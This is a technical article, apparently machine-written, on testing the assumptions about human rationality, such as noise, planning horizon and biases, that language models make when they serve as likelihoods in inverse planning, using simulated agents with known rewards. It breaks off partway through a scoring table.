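# Testing what language models assume about human rationality, using simulated agents

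## How a language model's predictions contain a theory of human choice

Inverse planning is a method for inferring what people want and believe from what they do. It starts with a model of how people choose actions, given their goals and beliefs, and uses it to find which goals and beliefs would make the observed actions likely. Cognitive scientists use the method to explain how people understand one another, and engineers use it in robots and software that have to adapt to a user without explicit instructions. Researchers have mostly written the model of choice by hand, as equations, but recent work often uses a language model instead. A language model learns from a very large body of text to predict which words come next, and researchers can ask it how likely a described person is to take a given action.

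Using a language model in place of equations lets researchers apply inverse planning to ordinary situations for which nobody could write the equations. Any model of choice includes assumptions about how consistently people pursue their goals, how far ahead they look and which mistakes they tend to make. These assumptions appear as numbers in equations, but nobody has written down the ones that a language model's answers depend on, so researchers can recover them only by testing. They mainly do this with simulated agents, which are programs that choose actions from a known reward, belief and planning rule, so that researchers can compute their true action probabilities.

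### From an action to a goal

Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum (2009), in *Action understanding as inverse planning*, begin with a woman who is walking down a street, stops, turns and runs the other way. She may be behaving erratically, she may have changed her mind, or she may have just posted a letter and be hurrying to her next errand. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating probabilities on evidence, weighs such explanations by how well each one predicts the behaviour:

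P(goal | action, situation) ∝ P(action | goal, situation) × P(goal | situation)

The sign ∝ means "is proportional to". The last term is the prior, the probability of the goal before seeing the action. The middle term is the likelihood, the probability that a person with that goal would take this action. We multiply the two for every candidate goal, then rescale the results to sum to one. This gives the posterior, the probability of each goal given the action. The formula includes beliefs as well as goals, since someone who wants milk will open the cupboard if she thinks the milk is there.

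A language model can supply the likelihood. A researcher describes a person's situation, goal and belief, and the model assigns a probability to an action. That probability is a language-model likelihood. Suppose Maria is in a kitchen, wants an apple and thinks the apples are in the fridge. The model assigns a probability of 0.90 to her opening the fridge next. If she instead wants a plate and thinks the plates are in the cupboard, it assigns 0.05. If both goals were equally likely beforehand and she opens the fridge, the posterior probability that she wants an apple is 0.90 / (0.90 + 0.05), or about 0.95. With likelihoods of 0.60 and 0.30, it would be about 0.67.

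Several systems now work this way. Gelpí, Xue and Cunningham (2025), in *Towards Machine Theory of Mind with Large Language Model-Augmented Inverse Planning*, do the Bayesian arithmetic in ordinary code. *AutoToM* (Zhang, Jin and colleagues, 2025) automates the choice of which mental states to infer. *Structured LLM Reasoning for Zero-Shot Human–Robot Coordination Under Hidden Goals* (2026) applies the approach to a robot that has to guess what its human partner is trying to build.

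### Noise, horizon, discounting and bias

A planner is a rule that turns an agent's reward and beliefs into action probabilities. The most common planner in this field is the Boltzmann model, which takes its name from a distribution in statistical mechanics:

p(a | s) ∝ exp(β Q(s, a))

Here s is the situation, a is an action, and Q(s, a) is the value of that action: the total reward the agent can expect if it takes a now and then follows its plan. The agent is more likely to choose better actions, but may still choose worse ones. With two options whose values differ by Δ, it chooses the better one with probability 1 / (1 + exp(−βΔ)).

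β is the noise parameter. Despite the name, a higher β means less noise. At zero, choice is completely random, and as β grows towards infinity the agent always picks the best option. Someone who prefers tea but now and then takes coffee, for no reason that has to do with either drink, is noisy in this sense. Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, list several justifications for the formula. It is the most random distribution that still satisfies certain constraints from observed behaviour, and it also follows from a picture of people as having to spend energy to find out which option is best.

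The planning horizon is the number of future steps an agent takes into account. A driver who turns into the emptiest street at every junction is looking one step ahead, and may end up in a dead end that a driver with a horizon of five turns would have avoided. An observer who overlooks a person's horizon can misread what that person wants. *Human irrationality* (2021) describes a simulated person on a grid who looks at most four steps ahead and walks to a nearby reward. Another reward lies beyond those four steps, so the person does not consider it. An observer who assumes the Boltzmann model still concludes from this choice that the near reward cannot be much worse than the far one.

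The discount factor, γ, is the number by which a reward's value is multiplied for each step of delay. If γ is 0.95 per day, a person values $110 tomorrow at $104.50 today and would rather wait for it than take $100 now. If γ is 0.90, the person values it at $99 and takes the $100.

A bias is a systematic departure from the best action. It pushes choices in the same direction each time, whereas random errors tend to cancel out over many choices. Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman (2015), in *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents*, study one such bias, hyperbolic discounting, in which a reward delayed by d days might keep 1/(1 + d) of its value. A person who discounts this way takes $100 now over $110 tomorrow. The same person prefers $110 in 31 days to $100 in 30 days, but switches to the $100 when day 30 arrives. No constant discount factor γ produces that reversal, because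 thirty extra days would shrink both sums by the same factor.

Whether an observer allows for bias or only for noise can change what they conclude about a person's preferences. In one example from Evans and colleagues, a simulated person ends up at a donut shop twice and at a vegetarian café once. Under a model that allows only for noise, the observer would infer that the person prefers donuts. Their model, which allows for temptation at close range, gives a probability of 0.59 that the person prefers the vegetarian café.

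Zhi-Xuan and colleagues argue that human error should not be described as noise, because framing effects and loss aversion are systematic and adding randomness does not reproduce them. However, Ghosal, Zurek and colleagues (2022), in *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards*, found that fitting β to data improved reward inference even when the person's errors were biases rather than noise. In practice, a well-chosen β seems to reduce the effect of a bias on the inferred rewards, even though it does not describe the bias.

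### The same choices, read with two values of β

The simplest case shows how strongly an observer's inference depends on β. A person prefers either A or B by one unit, and the observer starts with equal odds on the two possibilities. The observer then watches some choices and applies Bayes' rule with the Boltzmann model. Each choice of A multiplies the odds that the person prefers A by exp(β), and each choice of B divides them by exp(β). The table gives the resulting probability that the person prefers A.

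| Choices observed | Observer assumes β = 1 | Observer assumes β = 4 |
|---|---|---|
| A once | 0.73 | 0.98 |
| B once | 0.27 | 0.02 |
| A four times, B once | 0.95 | more than 0.9999 |

Both observers have seen the same choices and started from the same prior, so their confidence differs only because they make different assumptions about how reliable people are. The β = 1 observer needs A to lead by five choices to pass 99% confidence, while the β = 4 observer needs a lead of two.

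The second row shows the danger of assuming a high β. If the person prefers A and picked B by mistake, the β = 4 observer has nearly ruled out the truth after a single slip. Ghosal and colleagues prove more generally that the observer's confidence rises with the assumed β, and that after a suboptimal choice the likelihood of the person's true reward falls exponentially as β increases. They advise researchers who cannot estimate β well to guess low, although the observer then needs more evidence to learn anything.

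Even researchers who write out their equations often leave β at a default value. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) notes that omitting β from the formula is equivalent to setting it to 1. The reference formula for human choice in *Large Language Models Assume People are More Rational than We Really are* (Liu, Geng and colleagues, 2024) omits β in this way. Reinforcement learning from human feedback is a training method in which people compare a system's outputs and a program fits a reward function to their comparisons. The standard version of this method still holds β fixed, according to *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* (2026).

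### Why the assumption is hard to see in a language model

A reader can at least find the rationality parameter in a hand-built planner, or notice that it is missing. *Adaptive Social Learning using Theory of Mind* (Ying, Truong and colleagues, 2025) models a player in a treasure hunt with a Boltzmann-type rule, in which β multiplies the estimated cost of reaching the goal. Anyone who thinks this β is too high can change it and rerun the inference.

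*MMToM-QA* (2024) starts with a conventional planner: an agent with a goal, a belief and a discount factor γ, who acts to maximise reward. Computing the action probabilities from that definition is the slow step, so the researchers use a language model instead. They describe the state, the goal and the belief in symbols and take the probability that the model assigns to the observed action. The formal description of the agent still contains γ, but the inference no longer uses it. Zhang, Ouyang and colleagues (2025), in *Overcoming Multi-step Complexity in Multimodal Theory-of-Mind Reasoning*, write the true action probability as the language model's estimate plus an error term ε. If the language model systematically overestimated people's foresight, ε would include that error along with all the others.

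Andreas (2022) argues in *Language Models as Agent Models* that, because people write to achieve goals, a model can predict the next word better if it represents the probable writer's beliefs and goals. Any regularities in how goals lead to actions in the training text can then shape its predictions. But the text is an imperfect record of behaviour. Liu and colleagues suggest that editing removes mistakes from books and articles, which could lead a model to expect too few mistakes from people. A model's assumptions may also vary by subject, so that it treats people as careful with money and careless with food, whereas a planner with β = 2 uses that value for every choice.

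Researchers can infer β from a language model's prediction if they know how strongly the person prefers one option to the other. Suppose the language model gives a probability of 0.90 to A for a person who prefers A by exactly one unit. Under the Boltzmann model, the implied β is ln(0.90/0.10), or about 2.2. If the true difference is two units, the same 0.90 implies a β of 1.1, because the formula contains only the product of β and value. This is why, according to the survey of learning from human feedback, estimating β requires a calibration reward, a task whose reward the researcher already knows. Researchers have to assign such a reward to human participants and hope they adopt it, but a simulated agent is built with a known reward.

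### What an audit asks, and in what order

In *Cognitive science as a source of forward and inverse models*, Ho and Griffiths (2021) distinguish two directions of reasoning about people. A forward model predicts behaviour from mental states. For example, a person who wants a burger and believes there is a burger joint down the street will probably walk down the street. An inverse model infers the desire and belief from the walk. In a forward test of a language model, researchers state a person's goal and belief and ask what the person will do. In an inverse test, they show the person's actions and ask what the person wants or believes. The results may disagree, since a model could predict noisy behaviour and still interpret every action as deliberate.

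Both tests concern other people's choices, so the question must ask about those and not the model's own. Liu and colleagues asked language models which of two gambles a participant would choose and, in a separate task, which the model itself would choose. Only the first question tests what a model expects of people.

Simulated agents can show what a language model assumes about human choice, but not whether that assumption is true of people. If the model's probabilities match those of an agent with β = 4, the researcher learns how consistent the model assumes people are, but not how consistent they actually are. Psychologists have long measured human observers' assumptions in the same way. Baker and colleagues asked 16 volunteers to judge where animated figures in a maze were heading. Their planner fit these judgments best with β = 2.0 and a penalty for each move proportional to its distance.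 That β describes what the volunteers expected of the figures.

Answering the second question requires data on human behaviour, and human opinion is a poor substitute. Liu and colleagues found that language models overestimate how rationally people act, and note that people make the same mistake about each other. A model's wrong predictions about human behaviour can therefore look right to human judges.

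Published studies have carried out many parts of such an audit separately, but none appears to have run the whole sequence on one language model. In order, the steps are:

1. Build simulated agents with known rewards, beliefs, planners and biases, and compute their action probabilities.
2. Describe the same situations to the language model in words, read its probability for each available action, and score the distance from each agent's true probabilities.
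3. Fit the noise level, planning horizon and biases that best explain the model's answers, after checking on simulated data that the fitting method returns the values that generated them.
4. Repeat questions with one fact changed and everything else held fixed, to see whether the answers move as the fitted values predict.
5. Run the inverse test, and compare the model's conclusions with those of an exact observer, a program that applies Bayes' rule with the agent's true planner.
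6. Add simulated opponents, whose best action depends on what the other side will do, and estimate how many rounds of "she thinks that I think" the model attributes to people.
7. Compare the recovered values with measurements of human behaviour.
8. Correct or replace the assumptions that fail the comparison, and test again.

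## Building simulated agents with known rewards, beliefs and biases

A researcher specifies a simulated agent by writing down a world, a reward, a belief and a planner. The world lists the possible states, the actions available in each, and the probability of each outcome of each action. The reward assigns a number to each outcome. The belief is the probability the agent gives to each possible state of the world, and these probabilities may be wrong.

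Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019), in *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*, treat the planner as a function that accepts any world and any reward. A researcher can therefore place the same short-sighted agent in different maps and compute what it would do in each. The world can also be a choice between flights, or a game against an opponent who reasons a fixed number of steps ahead.

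Most planners start from the Bellman equation, which defines the value of an action as its immediate reward plus the discounted value of acting as well as possible afterwards:

Q(s, a) = r(s, a) + γ Σ T(s′ | s, a) max Q(s′, a′)

T(s′ | s, a) is the probability that action a in situation s leads to situation s′, and the sum runs over all next situations. An optimal agent always takes the action with the highest Q, while a Boltzmann agent chooses at random, with higher-Q actions more likely. *Human irrationality* models biases as changes to this equation, and Ghosal and colleagues simulate biased people in the same way. For example, stopping the calculation after a few steps gives an agent with a short planning horizon, and replacing T with a version that overstates the probability of good outcomes gives an agent that underestimates risk.

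### Nine agents in one small town

Evans and colleagues designed a map to tell several types of agent apart. A walker sets out to eat and can go to a vegetarian café or to either of two branches of a donut shop. The numbers here are illustrative. The café is worth 12 and a donut 5. The near donut shop is four steps from the start, and the far one is five. The café is eight steps away by the direct route, which passes right beside the far donut shop, or ten by a detour that avoids both shops.

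| Agent | What differs from the optimal agent | What it does |
|---|---|---|
| Optimal, γ = 0.95 per step | Nothing | Takes the direct route to the café |
| Boltzmann-noisy, β = 1 | Chooses routes in proportion to exp(βQ) | Direct route 67%, detour 31%, a donut shop 2% |
| Short horizon | Looks only four steps ahead | Goes to the near donut shop |
| Naive hyperbolic discounter | Discounts by 1/(1 + d), and expects to keep its present plan | Sets off for the café, ends up at the far donut shop |
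| Sophisticated hyperbolic discounter | Discounts by 1/(1 + d), and predicts its own later choices correctly | Takes the detour to the café |
| Overconfident | Believes risks are a fifth of their true size | Crosses ice that the optimal agent avoids |
| Underconfident | Believes risks are three times their true size | Avoids ice that the optimal agent crosses |
| Inattentive to ice | Plans on a map with no ice | Crosses ice however dangerous it is |
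| Forgetful | Loses memories at random | Turns back to reread a notice saying which café is open |

The café eight steps away is worth 12/9, or 1.33, to both hyperbolic discounters at the start, and the near donut shop is worth 5/5, or 1.00, so the naive agent heads for the café. Four steps later, the far donut shop is one step away and worth 5/2, or 2.5, while the café is still four steps away and worth 12/5, or 2.4, so the agent stops for a donut. The sophisticated agent foresees this, so it compares the near shop at 1.00 with the detour at 12/11, or 1.09, and takes the detour. In the equations of Evans and colleagues, the two agents differ only in how they predict their own future choices. The naive agent assumes that its later self will still measure delays from the current step, whereas the sophisticated agent knows that its later self will measure them from whatever step it has reached.

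The three agents in the table that misjudge or overlook ice need an icy patch on the direct route. Suppose a fall carries a penalty of 10. Without ice, the optimal agent values the direct route at 7.96 and the detour at 7.18, a difference of 0.78, so it should cross the ice only if the chance of falling is below 7.8%. At a true risk of 10%, the optimal agent takes the detour, but the overconfident agent believes the risk is 2% and crosses. At a true risk of 5%, the optimal agent crosses, but the underconfident agent believes the risk is 15% and takes the detour. The inattentive agent behaves like the overconfident one unless the ice is very dangerous. At a true risk of 45%, the overconfident agent believes the risk is 9% and takes the detour, while the inattentive agent still crosses.

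### Learning a planner from tasks with known rewards

Many of these agents come from Shah and colleagues, who asked whether a program could learn a person's biases from data instead of relying on guesses about them. They give the example of a student who starts a paper a month early, expects it to take two weeks, and misses the deadline. An observer who allows only for random error cannot tell whether the student underestimated the work or wanted to finish late.

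The twelve simulated agents were an optimal agent, five biased agents (naive, sophisticated, short-sighted, overconfident and underconfident), and a Boltzmann-noisy version of each of these six. They moved around randomly generated grids of 14 by 14 squares, and a move sometimes sent the agent sideways. Seven squares in each grid carried rewards or penalties.

Behaviour alone cannot identify an agent's reward and planner, because any reward can explain the behaviour when paired with some planner. If the reward is known, only the planner has to be learned. Shah and colleagues therefore trained a neural network on 7,000 examples, each containing the map, the reward and the agent's behaviour. They then held the learned planner fixed and used it to infer the rewards in 1,000 further examples. Their second method used no known rewards and assumed instead that people are close to optimal. It started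 with a network trained to imitate an optimal agent, then adjusted the planner and the rewards together.

To score a method, they gave the inferred reward to an optimal planner and measured how much of the maximum true reward it collected.

| Method | All twelve agents | Optimal agent | Noisy agent | Noisy naive agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Network that assumes optimal choice | 67.0% | 87.3% | 8.5% | 52.8% |
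| Network that assumes Boltzmann choice | 79.7% | 73.9% | 90.7% | 77.3% |
| Network that learns the planner from known rewards | 89.5% | 86.9% | 91.4% | 98.5% |
| Network that learns the planner without known rewards | 86.4% | 88.5% | 91.3% | 75.8% |
| Exact calculation that assumes near-optimal choice | 71.9% | 98.1% | 8.7% | 47.7% |

On average, learning the planner beat assuming the wrong one. However, Shah and colleagues concluded that the loss from using a neural network outweighed this gain, since an exact calculation reached 98.1% for the optimal agent and the network only about 87%. Their figures support this for the six agents without noise, where the exact calculation always beat the network trained on known rewards. For most of the noisy agents, the exact calculation did far worse than the network because it made the wrong assumption about them. The best option would be an exact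 planner of the right type. Someone auditing a language model can use one, because they wrote the simulated agents' planners, and can supply the known reward by stating it in the question.

Many of the random maps behind these results probably revealed little about the agents' biases. The network that assumed optimal choice scored between 83% and 88% for all six noise-free agents, whether or not they were biased. Shah and colleagues suggest that an observer could do well just by noting where the agent ended up. On a map with no temptation, a naive discounter walks the same path as an optimal agent.

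### Agents that overlook things

In *Estimating cognitive biases with attention-aware inverse planning*, Banerjee, Cornelisse and colleagues (2025) built agents that leave objects out of their plans. Their DrivingWorld is a small grid in which a car has to reach a goal worth 100 points. The car loses one or two points for each move, 10 for hitting a traffic cone, and 100 for hitting a parked car, which also ends the drive. Ice carries no penalty itself, but it makes the car slip sideways with probability 0.4, possibly into another object.

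Before setting off, the agent picks a set of objects to keep in mind, C, and then follows the best plan for a world that contains only those objects. It picks the set with probability

P(C) ∝ exp(V(C) − |C| + Σ λᵢ nᵢ(C))

V(C) is the plan's expected reward in the real world, |C| is the number of objects in the set, and nᵢ(C) is the number of those objects of type i. The attention weight λᵢ is the bias. If the weight on ice is −10, the agent is more likely to remember one more ice patch than to leave it out only if remembering it improves the plan by more than 11 points. In one scenario, an agent with this weight drove over the first ice patch and avoided the second. With a weight of −100, it drove over both and risked sliding into the parked cars.

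Banerjee and colleagues then simulated 1,000 agents, with weights for ice, cones and parked cars drawn at random between −50 and 50. They recorded 125 drives by each agent over 25 scenarios and searched for the three weights that made those drives most likely. The estimates followed the true weights closely for ice and cones, but much less closely for parked cars, where a bias is potentially most dangerous. Hitting a parked car lowers the reward so much that an agent has good reason to notice one in its way even if its weight biases it against noticing, so agents with very different weights for parked cars drive alike.

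They also tested whether a standard planner with unlimited attention could reproduce the driving of an inattentive agent. They fitted the planner's noise, rate of random moves, discount factor and bonus for driving on ice to 100 drives by one agent that tended to ignore ice. The fitted driver was noisier than the original and sometimes failed to reach the goal. The original crossed two ice patches about equally often, but the fitted driver largely avoided one of them. If an auditor's candidate agents don't include inattentive ones, extra noise and an adjusted reward may not make up for the omission.

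A further test used ten recorded traffic scenes from the Waymo Open Motion Dataset. A trained driving program controlled one car and could see only one other vehicle, while the other vehicles followed their recorded paths. Three weights determined which vehicle the program was likely to see, based on that vehicle's position, its heading and whether it was approaching. Banerjee and colleagues simulated 215 drivers and reliably recovered their weights from 80 drives each, or about 12 minutes of driving. The test shows that the method can handle realistic scenes, but because the drivers were simulated, it doesn't show whether these three weights describe human attention. The agents also chose what to notice only once, at the start of a drive, whereas a person might notice a hazard such as ice halfway through.

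### Agents that forget

A forgetful agent may start with accurate beliefs and later lose them. *More Than Irrational* (Zhu, Katt and Kaski, 2025) places such agents in a T-shaped maze. An object in a room at the bottom shows which arm of the T holds the reward, so the agent has to look at the object, remember it and walk to the matching arm. At every step, the agent forgets each stored sighting of the object with probability θ. It chooses well given what it still remembers, and its plan accounts for its forgetfulness.

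With θ = 0, the agent looked once and went straight to the correct arm. With θ = 0.4, it stayed to look several times. This makes sense because a single sighting survives three rounds of forgetting with probability 0.6³, or about 0.22, while the chance that at least one sighting survives rises to about 0.40 with four looks in a row. With θ = 0.7, the agent set off, forgot, and went back to check. With θ = 1, it did not look and picked an arm at random. An observer who saw only the θ = 0.7 agent turning back in the corridor might mistake its behavior for noise.

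The true action probabilities of such an agent are harder to compute, because two agents with identical histories may remember different things. The researcher has to average over everything the agent could have forgotten. Zhu and colleagues approximate this average with weighted random samples and use it to estimate θ from the agent's behaviour. Over 100 steps the average error fell to 0.009, on a scale from 0 to 1, with most of the improvement in the first 20 to 30 steps. In their example, where the true θ was 0.4, the estimate stayed between 0.4 and 0.6 before settling, because the two kinds of agent often act alike. The noisiest agents took longer to identify, and their final estimates were less accurate.

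### Checking that the parameters can be recovered

Parameter recovery tests whether agents' parameters can be inferred from their behaviour, and it doesn't require a language model. The researcher picks parameter values, simulates choices from them, fits the planner to those choices as if the values were unknown, and compares the estimates with the true values. If the researcher can't distinguish two agents by their choices, even when fitting the exact form of planner that generated those choices, the same task can't show which agent a language model's predictions resemble.

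Sfeir, Hess and colleagues ran this test in *A Bayesian latent class reinforcement learning framework* (2025), using a model of how drivers learn which of two routes is faster. They generated 100 artificial datasets, each with the same 83 drivers and 20 choices per driver as their real study. When all drivers shared one set of parameters, the correlation between true and estimated values was at least 0.94 for every parameter. When the data mixed two types of driver, the correlations for the sensitivity parameter, which plays the role of β, were between 0.78 and 0.89. These lower correlations matter for an audit because β is often the first thing a researcher wants to know.

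Adding parameters can make recovery much worse. In *Inferring Hidden Motives*, Stanley, Zhang and Lewis (2025) simulated 73 people who each made 60 choices between two ways of dividing payoffs with someone else, then fitted models with between one and nine parameters. The average correlation between true and recovered values was 0.97 with one parameter, 0.90 with three, 0.63 with seven and 0.44 with nine. Recovery also varied widely within a model. With seven parameters, the correlation was 0.86 for altruism, the weight on the other person's payoff, but only 0.37 for the exponent that describes how reactions to inequality grow with its size.

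Some of this is due to a shortage of data. In a simpler simulation by Stanley and colleagues, artificial observers estimated how altruistic a chooser was. Their estimates had a correlation with the true values of 0.93 to 0.95 for the most consistent choosers and 0.80 to 0.84 for the noisiest, who would need to be observed for longer. But no amount of data can separate parameters that have the same effect. Suppose a person's utility is a times their own payoff, plus b times the other person's, minus c times the difference (their own payoff minus the other's). This is the same as (a − c) times their own payoff plus (b + c) times the other's. Raising a and c by one and lowering b by one leaves the utility unchanged, so the three parameters cannot all be recovered from choices.

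Weak recovery for individuals is sometimes acceptable in a study of a group. Stanley and colleagues found that their estimates of one exponent were imprecise for each person (a correlation of 0.67) but almost unbiased on average across the 73 participants. An audit of one language model has no group to average over, so the relevant recovery figures are those for individual agents.

Researchers run a similar check on types of agent, known as model recovery. They simulate each type, fit every candidate planner to the results, and calculate how often each planner fits best. *Estimation-uncertainty affects decisions with and without learning opportunities* (2025) used 200 virtual participants per model. The proportions form a table called a confusion matrix, with the true types along one side and the selected types along the other. If recovery is perfect, every cell on the diagonal is 1. *Humans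 are more prosocial in poor foraging environments* (2026) ran both checks. It simulated 100 agents per model to see whether the types could be told apart, then simulated 5,000 agents from the winning model and recovered their parameters with correlations above 0.80.

### Choosing situations in which the agents act differently

Better situations can often fix poor recovery, and a researcher can find them in advance by computing what each agent would do in every candidate situation. Stanley and colleagues programmed players with fixed motives, including a selfish player, a competitive player and a utilitarian player who values both payoffs equally. All three accept an option that gives the chooser 4 more and the other person 2 more, so that option can't distinguish them. Only the competitive player refuses an option that gives the chooser 2 more and the other person 4 more. Only the utilitarian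 accepts one that takes 2 from the chooser and gives the other person 4. The last two options together are enough to identify each player.

Stakes should be close to the point at which an agent would change its mind. In the town with the icy route, the researcher would learn little about overconfidence from a fall risk of 1% or 90%, because the optimal and overconfident agents would make the same choice. Estimating noise also requires moderate stakes. Suppose an agent has β = 1 and the researcher wants odds of 20 to 1 against β = 4. If one option is better by one unit, the researcher needs to observe about six choices on average. If it is better by 0.1 units, the researcher needs about 270, because an agent with either β would choose almost at random. If it is better by five units, an agent with either β would almost always choose correctly, so the researcher has to wait for a rare mistake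 and needs about 32 choices.

Some situations should include an option that matters for only one explanation. In the map by Evans and colleagues, that option is the near donut shop. The short-sighted agent stops there, while the naive discounter passes it and gives in later. Without the near shop, the short-sighted agent might head for the far shop and act just like the naive discounter. Where two agents still act alike, a second version of the situation can separate them. The underconfident agent and the sophisticated discounter both take the detour when the direct route has a 5% risk of a fall on the ice. If the ice melts, the underconfident agent returns to the direct route, but the sophisticated discounter still avoids it.

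The description also has to include what the person knows. Someone who simply wants a donut and has not heard of the near shop will walk to the far one, just as the naive discounter does. When Evans and colleagues did not tell human observers what the walker knew, the observers more often explained the walk by a false belief or a plain preference than by temptation. Another group was told that the walker knew the town and saw two earlier trips that suggested a preference for the café. That group rated giving in to temptation as the best explanation. A language model given a description that omits what the person knows might likewise assume a false belief, and the researcher could mistake this for an assumption about self-control.

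Once the situations are fixed, the researcher should repeat the recovery tests on exactly that set, using the number of questions planned for the language model. If the tests still cannot distinguish two types of agent, the researcher should treat them as one type or add a situation that separates them.

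## Reading the model's action probabilities and scoring them

Once recovery tests show that a set of situations can tell the simulated agents apart, the researcher describes those situations to a language model and obtains a probability for each available action. Working systems obtain these probabilities in at least three ways, and the same model can give different numbers depending on the method. An audit should therefore use the same method and prompt as the system under test.

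### How working systems obtain a likelihood

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and assigns a probability to every possible next token. The probability of a phrase is the product of the probabilities of its tokens. Zhang and colleagues use these probabilities in their scalable Bayesian planner, which answers questions about people looking for objects in an apartment. As in *MMToM-QA*, they take the model's probability for the observed action as the likelihood. To compare two explanations of someone's behaviour, they sum the log of the ratio of the two likelihoods over all observed steps.

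The researcher has to adjust phrase probabilities before scoring them. Suppose Maria wants an apple, and the model assigns 0.30 to "opens the fridge" and 0.05 to "opens the cupboard". The other 0.65 belongs to other wordings and actions. If the fridge and the cupboard are the only options, the researcher divides each probability by their total, 0.35, and gets 0.86 and 0.14. Each extra token also tends to lower a phrase's probability, so "opens the second cabinet from the left" can get a lower probability than "opens the fridge" even if Maria is just as likely to open that cabinet. The researcher can avoid this by giving each action a one-letter label and reading the probabilities of the letters, but should also shuffle the order, because some models favour the first option in a list.

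The scalable planner also steers the large model with two small ones. Zhang and colleagues trained a small model on 20,000 examples from a household simulator and kept an untrained copy of it. They then combined the three models' probabilities:

p(action) ∝ p_large(action) × p_trained(action) / p_untrained(action)

On the MMToM-QA benchmark, steering raised the accuracy of the open-weight model Llama 3.1 405B from 69.4% to 81.3%. Most of the gain came from questions about the goal of someone whose belief had just changed, where accuracy rose from 21% to about 76%. Each question offers two answers, so guessing would score 50%. A score of 21% suggests that the unsteered likelihoods were systematically wrong about how people act after their beliefs change.

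Steering can also change the noise parameter that the system attributes to people. If all three models followed the Boltzmann rule with the same action values, the combined probabilities would follow it too, with β equal to β_large + β_trained − β_untrained. For example, values of 2, 3 and 1 would give the combined system a β of 4, which is higher than that of any of the three models. The training probably raises β, since it rewarded concise, successful actions over failed or long-winded ones. Auditing the large model alone would miss this change, so the researcher has to test the combined system.

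LAIP (LLM-augmented inverse planning), a system by Gelpí and colleagues, calls the language model separately for each hypothesis about the person. Each call prompts the model to assume that the hypothesis is true, reason about what the person would do, and give a probability for each possible move. Ordinary code then rescales the probabilities to sum to one and applies Bayes' rule, so the model doesn't have to compare hypotheses or keep track of earlier evidence.

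*AutoToM*, by a different Zhang and colleagues, asks the model whether a statement about the person is likely or unlikely, and the model answers with the letter A or B. The probability of the letter A can then serve as a likelihood, but it measures something different from the chance that the person takes the action. Suppose Maria wants either to get an apple or to tidy the kitchen. If she wants an apple, she will certainly open the fridge first. If she wants to tidy, she has ten equally good places to start, including the fridge. The true likelihoods of her opening the fridge first are then 1 and 0.1, which favour the apple by ten to one. But opening the fridge is reasonable under either goal, so a model could call it likely in both cases, and its answers would give almost no evidence about which goal she has.

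### Assumptions that come from the prompt

AutoToM's prompts make this outcome more probable, because the prompt for actions includes the instruction "If it's not certain but it's possible, it's likely." The same prompt also includes the rule that "any action that does not align with the belief is very unlikely", except when the person's goal is to hinder someone else. Another prompt describes a belief as very unlikely if it does not fit the person's latest observation, and a third describes people as quite likely to observe everything in their location.

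Together, these instructions describe someone who notices everything in the room, updates their beliefs at once and acts on them. A model that follows the instructions would give a low likelihood to the behaviour of the inattentive and forgetful agents in the previous section, whatever it might have assumed without them. The prompt therefore contains part of the theory of human choice in plain English, which a researcher can read and change.

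An example from the *AutoToM* paper shows how strong the resulting conclusions can be. Mark is looking for a salmon. He has opened the stove and four kitchen cabinets, and he is about to open the microwave. From this last step alone, AutoToM gives a probability of 0.998 that he thinks the salmon is in the microwave. If the two candidate beliefs were equally likely beforehand, the evidence favoured this one by about 500 to 1. But someone who has already tried five places might open the microwave just to rule it out. Running the question with and without the instruction about actions that don't fit beliefs would show how much of AutoToM's confidence comes from that instruction and how much from GPT-4o, the language model inside it.

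AutoToM also deletes hypotheses with very low likelihoods to save computation. Without this step, it used 53% more tokens and its accuracy hardly changed (80.2% instead of 80.9%). But the benchmarks may not test the step well if the people in their stories rarely make mistakes. When a real person makes a mistake, the system could delete the true explanation, and no later evidence would restore it. An auditor should record the likelihoods before any deletion.

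### LAIP compared with an optimal observer

Gelpí and colleagues compared LAIP with an optimal Bayesian model, making it one of the few working systems tested against a known planner. In the test, a person walks through a series of rooms to one of three restaurants (Chinese, Mexican or Japanese). Any of them may be closed, and the person can only find out by getting close enough to see. The observer has to work out which food the person prefers.

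In the first study, the person walks past the Chinese restaurant, gets close enough to see that the Japanese one is closed, turns back and eats Chinese food. This fits a person who likes Japanese food best and Chinese food second. Out of 20 hypotheses, LAIP using GPT-4o gave that ranking a probability of 48.4%, while GPT-4o gave it 1.2% when asked directly. When the Japanese restaurant was open and the person turned back anyway, LAIP lowered the probability of that ranking to 0.3%. It gave 41.8% to three hypotheses that fit weak or inconsistent preferences, including one that the person chooses at random.

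The second study used ten different walks and seven language models. Newer models have since overtaken all seven. In the optimal model, each restaurant is open with probability 0.95, and the person takes the most efficient path to their favourite restaurant, apart from a 1% chance of moving to a random room. The table shows how closely each language model's conclusions matched the optimal model's. Jensen–Shannon divergence measures how far apart two sets of probabilities are and is zero when they are identical.

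| Language model | Correlation, LAIP | Correlation, asked directly | Jensen–Shannon divergence, LAIP |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 0.96 | −0.10 | 0.022 |
| GPT-4o | 0.94 | 0.22 | 0.015 |
| LLaMA 3-70B | 0.74 | −0.10 | 0.068 |
| Gemma 2 | 0.68 | no result | 0.107 |
| Mixtral | 0.64 | 0.06 | 0.087 |
| GPT-3.5 | 0.62 | −0.15 | 0.113 |
| LLaMA 3-8B | 0.55 | −0.11 | 0.105 |

The prompt referred only to "a person" and did not describe a planner, so the close match for GPT-4o suggests that the model assumes people are fairly efficient. The match does not show that GPT-4o assumes an error rate of 1%, because correlation is a poor measure of confidence. Suppose the optimal model gives four hypotheses probabilities of 0.97, 0.01, 0.01 and 0.01, and a language model gives them 0.70, 0.10, 0.10 and 0.10. The correlation is 1, even though the language model's probabilities imply a far less reliable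 person. Jensen–Shannon divergence would detect the difference.

The comparison also concerns the final conclusions about preferences, which depend on several likelihoods. Two wrong likelihoods can cancel out, and one wrong likelihood can make the conclusion wrong even when the others are right. An audit can avoid this by comparing the action probabilities themselves, before Bayes' rule combines them.

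### Scoring against the agent's true probabilities

The Boltzmann-noisy walker from the previous section, with β = 1, took the direct route to the café 67% of the time, the detour 31% and a trip to a donut shop 2%. Suppose two language models, A and B, predict the walker's choices as follows.

| | Simulated agent | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct route | 0.67 | 0.90 | 0.50 |
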